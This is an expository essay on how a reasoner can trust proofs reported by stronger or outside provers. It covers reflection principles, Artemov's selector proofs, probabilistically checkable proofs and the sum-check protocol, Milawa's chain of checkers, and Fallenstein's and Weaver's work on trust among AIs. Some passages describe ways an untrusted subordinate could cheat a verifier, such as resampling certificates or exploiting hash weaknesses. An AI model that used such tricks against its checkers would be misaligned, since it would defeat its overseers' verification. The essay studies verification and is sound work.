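The proof that every Goodstein sequence ends at 0 replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The term 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω. The next term, 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. No sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so the Goodstein sequence must stop, and it can stop only at 0.

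All these ordinals lie below ε₀, the ordinal Gentzen used. The proof needs induction up to ε₀ to cover every starting number in one argument, and PA lacks that induction. For any one starting number, however, induction up to a particular ordinal below ε₀ is enough, and PA can prove this weaker induction.

Let G(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0". PA proves each G(n), and, as Gadsby sets out, it also proves that it does so, because the recipe for turning n into a proof of G(n) is itself elementary. The principal can therefore reason:

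1. ∀n □_PA G(n), which PA proves.
2. ∀n (□_PA G(n) → G(n)), by uniform reflection for PA.
3. ∀n G(n), from lines 1 and 2.

PA together with uniform reflection for PA thus proves Goodstein's theorem. The principal needs uniform reflection only for Σ1 sentences, since each G(n) is the statement that a program halts. Local reflection would not help here, because applying it to these reports gives only G(0), G(1), G(2) and so on, each of which PA already proves.

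If a subordinate with stronger axioms reports a proof of the general theorem, the principal can argue in the same way with S in place of PA, and it only has to trust its own theory, not the stronger one. This shortcut does not extend much further. Gadsby shows that if PA proves that each case of "this function has a value" is provable, the function grows only a little faster than functions that PA proves always have a value. Harvey Friedman's finite versions of Kruskal's theorem on trees lie beyond this limit. PA proves each instance but does not prove that every instance is provable in PA, so a principal that wants the general statement has to trust a stronger theory.

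### A PA principal with a subordinate that uses set theory

Suppose the subordinate reasons in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets, and reports a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the Π1 sentence in the table about sums of two primes. The principal needs only Con(ZF). It cannot prove Con(ZF) in PA, since Con(ZF) implies Con(PA), but it can add Con(ZF) as an axiom. It can then accept every Π1 theorem of ZF without adopting any axiom about sets.

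If the subordinate reports that P halts, the principal needs to assume Σ1 reflection for ZF, not just Con(ZF). Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which directly supports Con(ZF). This gives less support to Σ1 reflection, because a consistent theory can still prove that a program halts when it doesn't. A principal that accepts Σ1 reports usually does so because it thinks the axioms of ZF are true of something, or at least that they describe the natural numbers correctly.

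To accept the twin prime conjecture (for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2) on a report that ZF proves it, a principal that reasons in PA needs uniform Σ1 reflection for ZF. The table doesn't cover theorems of ZF that the language of PA cannot express, such as the theorem that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the natural numbers. The principal can record that ZF proves such a theorem and use any arithmetical consequences that ZF derives from it, but it has no φ to accept.

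### Does accepting a theory commit an agent to its reflection principles?

A principal that adds uniform reflection to PA goes beyond what PA proves and needs a reason to do so. One long-standing answer is that accepting PA already commits it to reflection. To accept PA is to regard its axioms as true and its rules as truth-preserving. Someone who thinks this already has grounds for thinking that every theorem of PA is true, and it would be odd for them to assert the axioms but refuse to assert reflection.

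Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, trace it to Alan Turing in 1939, Solomon Feferman in 1962, and Torkel Franzén. Feferman studied what happens when one repeatedly adds consistency statements or reflection principles along a sequence of theories indexed by ordinals. The thesis is popular, but Łełyk and Nicolai observe that philosophers still lack a satisfactory account of the step from a theory to its reflection principles. They try to supply one by giving axioms for the minimal commitments that come with a theory. The related account in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) includes uniform reflection among those commitments.

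Other defenders start from what a believer is entitled to think. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* argues from the notion of mathematical certainty that believing a theory commits one to further sentences, such as its consistency statement. If that argument establishes only a commitment to consistency, it justifies a principal that reasons in PA in accepting reports that PA proves a Π1 sentence, but not reports that PA proves a Σ1 sentence. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) compares several theories of implicit commitment and favours Cezary Cieśliński's, which formalises believability rather than truth.

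Walter Dean objected in 2015 that the thesis conflicts with some reasonable motives for accepting a theory. William Tait argued in 1981 that primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA, captures exactly the reasoning that does not appeal to completed infinities. Daniel Isaacson has argued that PA proves exactly the arithmetical truths that people can grasp from their understanding of the natural numbers alone. A follower of Isaacson need not doubt Con(PA), but thinks that recognising its truth takes concepts from outside arithmetic. If accepting PA committed this person to Con(PA), they could not consistently stop at PA, which their position holds is the natural place to stop.

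The strength of the objection depends on whether these positions are tenable. Schirn and Niebergall (2005), in *Finitism = PRA?*, dispute Tait's account of the finitist functions and call his account of the finitist theorems untenable. Dopico (2024), in *A defense of Isaacson's thesis*, raises a challenge to Isaacson and argues that it can be met. Brauer formulates the thesis in a way meant to avoid Dean's difficulties.

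Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, take an intermediate position. On their view, everyone who accepts a theory has to accept a fixed core of principles, such as the statement that its axioms are true. Whether they also have to accept reflection principles depends on why they accepted the theory, so two people can accept PA and reasonably disagree about uniform reflection. This seems the most useful version for delegation because it considers the principal's reasons for accepting the theory. A principal that uses PA because it takes PA to be true of the numbers has a reason to add reflection, but one that uses PA as a convenient set of rules, with no view about truth, has none.

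PA + ¬Con(PA) also shows that the thesis cannot hold for every consistent theory regardless of the reasons for accepting it. Reflection for this theory implies that the theory is consistent, and hence that PA is consistent, so an agent committed to both the theory and its reflection would be committed to a contradiction. A defender can reply that nobody has good reason to accept this theory. That seems right, but it means that reflection is only as safe as the reasons for accepting the axioms.

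Even if the thesis is correct, it covers only theories that the principal accepts. A principal that accepts PA may be committed to trusting PA, but that commitment gives it no reason to trust ZF. It needs separate grounds for Con(ZF), such as set theory's track record, or it has to accept the axioms of ZF as well, in which case it is no longer a PA principal.

### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

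Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that the principal can know that PA is consistent without going beyond PA. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that logicians have formalised consistency wrongly. David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, wanted to know, for each derivation, that it contains no contradiction. Artemov reads this as a series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The sentence Con(PA), which is ∀x C(x), is stronger, because in a non-standard model it also covers the non-standard numbers.

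PA proves each C(n) separately, but Artemov agrees that this alone is too little, since PA might not be able to confirm it. He asks for what he calls a selector proof, which has two parts:

- a selector, meaning a program s that turns any n into a PA proof of C(n);
- a verifier, meaning a PA proof that s succeeds for every n.

He says mathematicians already reason this way. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a rule for the product's coefficients and observe that, for any two polynomials, arithmetic proves the resulting equation.

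Artemov's selector takes a derivation D and measures how complex its formulas are. PA can define truth for formulas up to that complexity. The selector then writes out a proof that every line of D is true under this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D. A longer derivation may need a more complex truth definition, but PA can describe the whole procedure and prove that it works. This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since PA still doesn't prove Con(PA). According to *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), the theorem rules out only selector proofs whose outputs all draw on one finite set of PA's axioms.

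Timothy Chow replied to an earlier version on a mailing list for logicians in *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), calling the proposal tenable but old. He wrote that logicians have long known that PA proves the instances, and that many hesitate to call an infinite family of proofs a single elementary proof. He also rejected the suggestion that Gödel's theorem concerns only non-standard objects. Gödel showed that no real, finite PA proof ends in Con(PA).

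The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more damaging problem in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). If "T is consistent" means that T proves C(n) for every n, then a fragment of PA proves the consistency of every theory containing a little arithmetic, including PA + (0 = 1). This is because T can verify each C(n) by calculation if it has no contradiction, and if it has one, it proves everything, including each C(n). Artemov answered that his paper had considered this definition and rejected it. Heck replied that the proof in the paper was just an informal version of a proof about consistency in that sense.

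Grobner later turns the two cases into an explicit selector that works for any theory containing elementary arithmetic, including ZF. Artemov had already described such a selector and called its output a fake proof, because if n did code a contradiction, the selector would use that contradiction to "prove" that it didn't. He therefore requires a convincing informal argument first and treats the formal version as a check that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. This requirement is informal, but he fairly replies that the usual view also needs an informal judgement, namely that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version doesn't. His requirement also means that the reassurance comes from the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA at every step, and Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how far one trusts the theory.

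Selector proofs don't help a principal whose subordinate is stronger. Gadsby proves that, setting aside Artemov's informal requirement, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). This implication is trivial when W is PA, but PA doesn't prove it when W is PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed in 2019. ZF contains PA + Con(PA), so PA has no selector proof that ZF is consistent.

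The principal also cannot use a selector proof to accept a Π1 report from a subordinate that reasons in PA. If it knows □_PA φ and tries to repeat the four-step argument, step 4 leaves it with an unknown number q that codes a proof of 0 = 1, and it has to show that no such q exists. The verifier establishes that s(q) codes a PA proof of C(q). But to conclude C(q), the principal has to infer that a sentence is true from the existence of a proof it cannot inspect, which was the original problem.

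The principal is in a better position if the subordinate also reports a limit on the length of its proof. Suppose the principal knows that φ has a PA proof of at most a million symbols. Only finitely many files are that short, and PA proves Proof(p, φ) → φ for each such file p, so PA proves that the report implies φ. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns proofs of unlimited length. The principal can use a single truth definition for all formulas of up to a million symbols, much as Artemov's selector does for a single derivation, instead of going through the files one at a time, which would be hopeless. Grobner cites a related 1986 result of Pavel Pudlák that, for each m, PA proves that no PA proof of length at most m ends in a contradiction, and the length of the proof PA needs for this grows only polynomially with m.

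## Proofs too long to read

Suppose the subordinate has a proof in T, the principal's own theory, that P never halts, but the proof is 10¹⁵ symbols long. A principal that checks a billion symbols a second would need more than eleven days to check it, but it has only an hour. It needs either a shorter proof or good evidence that the long one is correct, obtained without reading the whole file.

### Stronger axioms shorten proofs

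In 1936 Gödel claimed that adding axioms about sets of numbers to arithmetic makes new theorems provable and also gives some old theorems far shorter proofs. He claimed the same for adding axioms about sets of those sets, and so on upwards, but gave no proof. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof and showed that the reduction in the number of lines has no upper limit.

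Almost any new axiom has a similar effect. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) gives a short argument for this due to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Let A be a sentence that T does not prove, and suppose a computable function f limited the saving from adding A, so that any theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in T + A also had a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T. If T + ¬A proves a sentence φ, then T proves "A or φ", and T + A proves "A or φ" in a couple of lines because A is an axiom there. So T would have a proof of "A or φ" within a length that a program could compute. The program could then decide whether T + ¬A proves φ by checking all the proofs up to that length. No program can do this for a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, so there is no such f.

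A stronger theory can shorten proofs even when it proves nothing new about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to ZF, here taken with the axiom of choice, and proves exactly the same theorems about sets. Let Con_ZF(m) be the sentence "no ZF proof of at most m symbols ends in a contradiction". Let m be a tower of n twos, which is already 2^65,536 for n = 5. GB proves Con_ZF(m) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, but the shortest ZF proof has length at least a fixed power of m.

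A principal that reasons in ZF may therefore receive a readable GB proof of a theorem about sets when any ZF proof of that theorem would be too long to write down. If the principal knows that GB proves no theorems about sets that ZF can't, it can conclude that a ZF proof exists. It can also adopt GB, but then it is trusting GB's axioms.

### Reading a few random places

If the principal wants to keep its own axioms, it can ask the subordinate to rewrite the long proof in a form that allows spot checks. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues proposed this in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991) for proofs that no single person can check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which by one estimate is 15,000 pages long.

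Spot checks do not work on an ordinary proof, because one bad line among a trillion invalidates it and a sample of a thousand lines would almost certainly miss that line. The subordinate therefore encodes the file redundantly. It treats the file's symbols as the values of a low-degree polynomial at certain points, and also writes down the polynomial's values at many other points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so changing one line of the proof changes most of the encoded file. Complexity theorists call the result a probabilistically checkable proof.

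Babai and colleagues showed that for any ε > 0, a proof of length N can be converted in time about N^(1+ε) into one that a program can check in time (log N)^O(1/ε). With ε = 0.1, the file of 10¹⁵ symbols would become roughly thirty times longer. A smaller ε shortens the encoded file but raises the power of the logarithm in the checking time. The logarithm stays manageable, since it is under 300 even when N is the number of particles in the visible universe. In 1992 Arora and colleagues showed that the checker needs to read only a constant number of bits.

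The checker accepts every correctly encoded proof. If it accepts a file with more than a small probability, the theorem has a proof, though the file may contain a few errors that a simple procedure can correct.

The theorem's statement needs the same encoding. A checker that reads a long statement in only a few places could miss a change from "greater than 2" to "greater than 1", and so accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Statements can be long because a self-contained statement includes all the definitions it depends on.

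Only the checker has to be reliable, and one checker works for every problem. Babai and colleagues therefore suggested that a single reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers running powerful but untrustworthy software. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, apply this idea to phones and laptops that rely on rented machines.

The subordinate can also save space by computing each requested symbol of the encoded file on demand, but then it could adapt its answers to the earlier questions. To prevent this, the principal runs a second copy of the subordinate's program separately, asks it one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejects the proof if the two answers differ. The principal repeats the whole procedure several times.

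### The sum-check protocol

One of the main tools behind these results is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented around 1990. It lets a principal confirm the value of a sum with far too many terms to add up.

Take g(x, y, z) = 2x²y + yz² + 3xz, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The subordinate claims that the eight values of g where x, y and z are each 0 or 1 add up to 12. The principal could easily add eight numbers, but with 50 variables there would be more than 10¹⁵ of them. The protocol goes as follows:

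1. The subordinate sends the polynomial s₁(X) that results from adding g(X, y, z) over the four choices of y and z. It is 4X² + 6X + 1. The principal checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 11 = 12, then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. It computes s₁(7) = 239, which leaves remainder 37.
2. The subordinate sends s₂(Y), the sum of g(7, Y, z) over the two choices of z, which is 96Y + 21. The principal checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 138, which leaves remainder 37. It picks 50 and computes s₂(50) = 74.
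3. The subordinate sends s₃(Z) = g(7, 50, Z), which is 50Z² + 21Z + 52. The principal checks that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = 175, which leaves remainder 74. It picks 10 and computes s₃(10) = 10.
4. The principal works out g(7, 50, 10) for itself and also gets 10, so it accepts.

Suppose the subordinate claims that the sum is 13. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the subordinate has to send a different quadratic, such as 4X² + 7X + 1. This differs from the true one by X, so the two agree only at 0. When the principal picks 7, the false quadratic gives 44 where the true value is 37, and the subordinate has to defend a false claim about a sum with one fewer variable.

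Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than 2 of the 101 numbers. So in each round, the principal's random choice has at most a 2/101 chance of turning the subordinate's false claim into a true one. The chance that this happens at least once in three rounds is at most 6/101, or about 6%. If it never happens, the principal finds the discrepancy at step 4. The chance that a false claim passes ten independent runs is at most (6/101)¹⁰, less than one in a trillion.

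This bound holds however clever or fast the subordinate is, because it has to send each polynomial before it knows the principal's next random number. But the bound depends on the size of the number system. With 50 variables, the bound modulo 101 is 100/101, which is useless. Modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of error in a single run is below one in 10¹⁶.

To apply the protocol to a proof, one assigns to each place in the file a quantity that is 0 if the local rule holds there and non-zero if it doesn't. The subordinate then claims that these quantities add up to 0 when each is multiplied by a random weight. The random weights make errors unlikely to cancel. The principal looks into the file only at step 4, when it needs values of the encoded proof at a random point.

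### Certificates that need no conversation

In the 1990s Silvio Micali showed how to replace the exchange of messages with a single short file, which he called a computationally sound proof. The subordinate applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, to each block of the encoded proof. It then hashes neighbouring pairs of these strings, then pairs of the results, until one string remains. This string commits the subordinate to the entire encoded proof, because changing a block would change the string unless the subordinate could find two inputs with the same hash. The subordinate hashes the final string again to determine which places the principal would have read, then sends the contents of those places and the hashes that connect them to the final string. For an encoded proof of 2⁵⁰ blocks and 32-byte hashes, each place needs 50 hashes, or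 1,600 bytes, so 200 places take about 320 kilobytes.

Unlike the sum-check protocol, this method depends for its security on how powerful the subordinate is. Certificates for false claims exist, and the method relies on their being too hard to find. A subordinate can alter its file slightly, get a new selection of places, and repeat this until it gets a selection that passes the check. An error probability of one in a trillion is low enough for a conversation, but not against a subordinate that can make a trillion attempts in private, so designers aim for something closer to one in 2¹²⁸. The principal also has to assume that the subordinate doesn't know a weakness in the hash function, which is hard to be sure of when it employs the subordinate for being better at mathematics.

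Cryptographers have built certificates of this general kind for Lean. Their system takes a theorem and its Lean proof and produces a certificate that keeps the proof secret. The certificate's size and checking time don't depend on the length of the proof. If OpenAI had a suitable formal version of its Yang–Mills proof, it could in principle convince outsiders that the proof exists without releasing it.

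Making the certificate is the computationally demanding part. In tests published in 2024, the system certified somewhat more than half of the theorems in Lean's standard library and about one in seven of those in mathlib, within four and a half minutes each. It also supports only part of Lean's logic. Proofs too long to check directly need certificates most, but they are also the hardest to certify.

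Such a system has to translate the proof checker into equations, and if the designers leave one out, a false theorem may pass. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a survey of security flaws in these systems and a tool that searches for missing equations. Ordinary proof checking can help, because a principal can check a proof of the error bound once, line by line, and then rely on the bound for every later certificate. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), a Lean library called ArkLib formalises the sum-check protocol and several others. But ArkLib treats the protocols in the abstract, so the software that runs them could still contain mistakes.

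A certificate that passes is strong evidence for □_T φ, the statement that φ has a proof in T. To conclude φ itself, the principal still needs one of the assumptions about T from the previous section, such as Con(T) if φ is the statement that P never halts. A passing certificate is also not a proof of □_T φ in T, because a certificate can pass even when φ has no proof in T.

### Milawa: replacing the checker with a faster one

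A principal that expects many long proofs can improve its own checker so that the proofs can be shorter. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa does this while keeping the original checker as the standard of correctness. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works.

Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in primitive steps. Even getting from "A or B" to "B or A" takes two of them: one writes "not A or A", which is an instance of a basic rule, and then combines it with "A or B". A richer checker could accept the swap as one step. A command called *switch* lets the user install a richer checker, but only after proving a "fidelity claim" about it:

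> For every file x that the new checker accepts, there is a file p that the original checker accepts as a proof of the same formula.

To prove this, Davis wrote functions that expand each new kind of step into primitive ones, then proved that these functions always produce a valid proof with the right conclusion. As Moore writes in *Milawa*, the long proof does not have to be generated, because Davis proves that it exists.

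Going straight to the final checker would have required a fidelity proof too large to build. Davis therefore went through eleven levels, proving the fidelity of each new checker with the one before it. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules of propositional logic, and its fidelity proof takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Level 11 accepts a whole series of automated proof procedures as one step. To measure the benefit, Davis and Myreen had Milawa write the same moderately difficult proof at each level, with results that include these:

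| Level | Size of the proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not completed, with more than 25 gigabytes allocated | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 27 | 163 |

Between levels 2 and 11 the proof becomes about 300 times smaller, and the time to check it falls from almost nine hours to under three minutes. But using the upgrades first requires checking their fidelity proofs, which together contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 gigabytes. Checking them all takes five days on the verified Lisp system that Davis and Myreen built to run Milawa.

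On the Kookamara website, Davis sums up the chain of trust: we trust checker A, and A shows that B is sound, so we can trust B, and the same argument applies to each later checker. "Sound" here means that B accepts only what A could also have accepted. The fidelity claims don't show that what A accepts is true, and by the second incompleteness theorem Milawa's logic cannot prove its own consistency. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant with a stronger logic, to prove separately that the kernel never proves anything false, however the user applies *switch*. Their theorem covers the kernel down to the machine code.

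### Parikh's rule

When Milawa accepts φ after a switch, it has in effect shown that φ has a primitive proof and concluded φ from that. Logicians call the general form of this step Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh: **from a proof of □φ in T, infer φ.**

Parikh's rule is weaker than the reflection principle □φ → φ, which T proves only when it already proves φ. If the reflection principle were an axiom, the principal could assume □φ and derive φ, and so could prove Con(T). Parikh's rule lets it infer φ only after it has proved □φ. If T is sound, any □φ it proves is true, so φ already has a proof in T and the rule adds no theorems.

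To use the rule safely, the principal has to trust T's Σ1 theorems, not just its consistency, because □φ is a Σ1 sentence. For example, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent and therefore that it proves every sentence. A Milawa built on this theory could prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts every file. After switching to that checker, it would accept 0 = 1, which the original checker would never accept.

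The rule can nevertheless make proofs far shorter. *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (2014) recalls Parikh's 1971 theorem that for every primitive recursive function g, there is a provable φ such that □φ has a proof with code number z, but every proof of φ has a code number above g(z). The function g can be an exponential or a tower of exponentials.

Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, gives an example. He was answering Rob Arthan, who had asked whether such a rule could really shorten proofs, since the proof assistant Nuprl had one. Let J(n) be a tower of n − 1 twos, so that J(4) = 16 and J(5) = 65,536. Using the diagonal lemma, construct a sentence Φ equivalent to "Φ has no proof in PA with a code number below J(1000)". PA can prove □Φ by considering two cases:

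- If Φ has a proof below J(1000), then PA proves Φ.
- If it has none, PA can confirm this by going through all the numbers below J(1000), which is itself a proof of Φ.

Either way PA proves Φ, and this argument has a code number below J(10). But Φ has no proof with a code number below J(1000). If it did, PA could recognise that proof by calculation and refute Φ, so PA would be inconsistent. A principal with Parikh's rule can therefore obtain Φ from a short file, while a principal without it would need a proof too long to fit in the universe. Koskensilta (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, answered the same question using sentences about the consistency of finite parts of PA.

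Solovay constructed Φ to have this property. As Pudlák notes, nobody can yet show that a theorem of ordinary mathematics has no short proof in a theory as strong as ZF. Milawa's factor of 300 is a better guide to what a principal would gain on ordinary problems, although it comes from a single proof.

### How long a proof that there is no short contradiction has to be

Certificates also give the principal an upper bound on the proof's length. The encoded file has a fixed size, so the certificate is evidence that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. As the previous section explained, such a bound lets a principal that shares the subordinate's axioms derive φ without assuming anything beyond T. To do this, the principal needs a T-proof of "if φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols, then φ". A method that supplies such a T-proof for every φ has to supply one for 0 = 1. In that case the implication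 is Con_T(n), the statement that no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The method therefore takes at least as much work as proving Con_T(n).

Pudlák's polynomial upper bound on the length of that proof holds for PA and ZF. Like Artemov's selector, it relies on a truth definition. T proves that every line of a proof is true under this definition, first for proofs of length 0, then for length 1, and so on up to n.

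Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also proved a lower bound. For some fixed ε > 0, every T-proof of Con_T(n) has more than n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's:

1. Let δ(n) be a sentence equivalent to "δ(n) has no T-proof of at most n symbols".
2. If δ(n) had such a proof, T could confirm this by a calculation of length polynomial in n, and so refute δ(n). That would produce a contradiction in T of length at most g(n), for some polynomial g.
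3. T can carry out step 2 itself. It therefore has a very short proof, polynomial in log n, that Con_T(g(n)) implies δ(n).
4. T is consistent, so by step 2 δ(n) has no proof of n symbols or fewer. A proof of Con_T(g(n)) much shorter than n would combine with step 3 to give one. So there is no such proof, and because g is a polynomial, Con_T(m) needs at least a fixed power of m.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each Con_T(n) in only about log n symbols by substituting n into the general statement.

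The best known bounds are close together. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the lower bound rises to about n/(log n)² in a version of logic with an extra rule for naming objects. The upper bound in that logic falls to about n for certain theories with finitely many axioms. Ignoring constant factors, if n is 10¹⁵, the lower bound is about 4 × 10¹¹ symbols and the upper bound is 10¹⁵. The known construction is therefore about as long as the proof the principal was trying to avoid reading, and no improvement could shorten it by more than a factor of a few thousand.

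The principal would have to do this work only once, because Pudlák's construction covers every T-proof up to length n, whatever the proof is about. After spending the eleven days or more on one such file, the principal could apply it to every later certificate for a proof of at most n symbols. Adding Con(T) as an axiom makes the proof of Con_T(n) much shorter, about log n symbols, but the principal would then be assuming more than T.

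The problem is probably worse if the subordinate's theory is stronger. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines Ulphia, who accepts only a system weaker than PA and would stop looking for a contradiction in PA if she saw a proof that none exists below some enormous length. Pudlák and others conjecture that in such weak systems the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in that bound. If so, any proof she could read would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, and she would have little reason to stop looking.

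Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. A principal reasoning in PA would then have no such proofs for a subordinate reasoning in PA + Con(PA). *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of this kind for PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. A subordinate can therefore assume slightly more than the principal while the proofs for these finite checks stay polynomial in length.

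## Using a theorem prover found in the environment

Suppose the principal comes across a theorem prover that someone else built. The principal examines the prover's code and establishes that it displays a sentence only after finding a proof of it in PA, the principal's own theory. The prover then displays a lemma A, "The program P never halts". The principal wants to connect its machinery to P, and it has proved that this action, X, is safe if A is true.

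An agent has naturalistic trust, a term used in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft report, if it treats a proof found by an outside system like its own as equal to one found internally. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) uses a display like this one to show that an agent reasoning in PA lacks such trust. The principal can establish □A, but by Löb's theorem it cannot prove □A → A unless it can already prove A. If its own search program had found the same proof and its verifier had checked it, the principal would have A as a theorem. The principal would treat the two results differently even if the two search programs were identical.

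Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, claims that only a line-by-line account of the proof could convince the principal of A. This is slightly too strong, because if the machine also displays an upper bound on the length of its proof, the principal can in principle derive A in PA, as the previous section explained.

A program can face the same difficulty with its own past work. A commenter on the post imagines a program that finds a proof of a statement, writes "a proof exists" to the hard drive, and shuts down. After a restart it finds the note but no proof, so it knows no more than if an outside prover had displayed the statement. In a related problem, which Weaver calls reflective trust, an agent proves that it could prove A, but the proof of A is too long for it to carry out. One example is Solovay's sentence Φ, which has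 no proof short enough to write down, although □Φ has a short proof.

### Acting on what is provably safe

Weaver suggests leaving the logic alone and relaxing the rule for acting. Let Safe(X) be the statement that X is safe. Under the old rule the principal does X only after proving Safe(X). Under the relaxed rule it may do X after proving Safe(X), or □Safe(X), or □□Safe(X), and so on for any number of boxes. The lemma on the display is now enough:

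1. The principal has proved A → Safe(X).
2. It therefore proves □(A → Safe(X)), by D1.
3. It establishes □A from its examination of the machine and the lemma on the display.
4. It proves □Safe(X) from lines 2 and 3, by D2.
5. The relaxed rule permits X.

If the machine proves only that A is provable and reports this, the principal learns □□A. The principal then uses D1 and D2 again to prove □□Safe(X), and may do X in this case too.

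The principal acts because its designers decided that □Safe(X) is a good enough reason. It does not conclude at any point that P never halts or that X is safe. The relaxed rule is Parikh's rule applied to actions instead of theorems, and like Parikh's rule, it is safe if the theory's Σ1 theorems are true. PA meets this condition, so a principal with unlimited time could have used the old rule to justify any action that the relaxed rule permits.

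### When the machine leaves out the number

Fallenstein discussed the suggestion with Yudkowsky at a workshop in December 2013, and both saw the same gap, which arises if the outside machine also follows the relaxed standard. Such a machine displays A once it has proved A, or □A, or □□A, and so on, without indicating which. The principal can then prove only that □ⁿA holds for some n, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, and hence that □ⁿSafe(X) holds for some n. The relaxed rule requires a proof of □ⁿSafe(X) for a particular n, so the principal is not allowed to act on the machine's result, even though both follow the same standard.

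The designers could extend the rule so that "□ⁿSafe(X) for some n" also permits X. But a machine that follows the extended rule may display A because it has proved "□ⁿA for some n". The principal then learns only that this sentence is provable, which the extended rule doesn't cover. Each further extension has the same problem at the next level.

A single self-referential rule covering all the steps would permit every action, including the most destructive ones. Using the diagonal lemma, the designers construct a sentence R(X) equivalent to "X is safe, or R(X) is provable", and let the principal do X when it has proved R(X). One half of this equivalence gives □R(X) → R(X), so by Löb's theorem PA proves R(X) for every X.

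### The thesis advisor's theorem

Fallenstein defends the principal's refusal with a parable. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning and states theorems only after proving them. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on for ever, because history in this world has no beginning. Each of them carefully checked that the previous one reasons correctly, and each counts the previous one's word as a proof. The young mathematician sees no problem, since she thinks infinitely many people have proved the theorem, all in slightly different ways. But nobody has ever given an argument for the theorem itself, and 0 = 1 could have been passed down in the same way.

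The advisors reason in a theory that asserts its own reflection principle. Let PA* be PA together with the axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ means provability in PA* itself. The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma allows it. Löb's theorem applies to PA*, and since PA* proves □φ → φ for every φ, it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Adding reflection for PA to PA is harmless by comparison. A mathematician who does so can believe an advisor who reasons in PA, but not one who has also added reflection.

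Fallenstein concludes that something has to decrease along the chain, so that a finite number of steps leads back to someone who proved the theorem directly. The strength of the theories could decrease, with each advisor using a weaker theory than her student, but that is unsatisfactory if the aim is to trust a reasoner as strong as oneself.

In Weaver's relaxed rule, the number of boxes decreases instead. Suppose every machine displays a number along with the lemma, and a machine that has proved A directly displays 0. A machine that relies on another one displaying A and 1584 can display A only with 1585 or more, because it can add boxes using D3 but can't remove them. Anyone who sees A with 1585 therefore knows that a machine at most 1585 steps back has proved A directly. All the machines reason in PA, so none is weaker than the one that relies on it. A machine in an endless chain of reliance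 could not display any number.

### Does a chain of weaker theories have to end?

Fallenstein also guessed, without a proof, that the chain must end if each advisor uses a sound theory weaker than her student's. Whether it must end depends on what each theory proves about the next.

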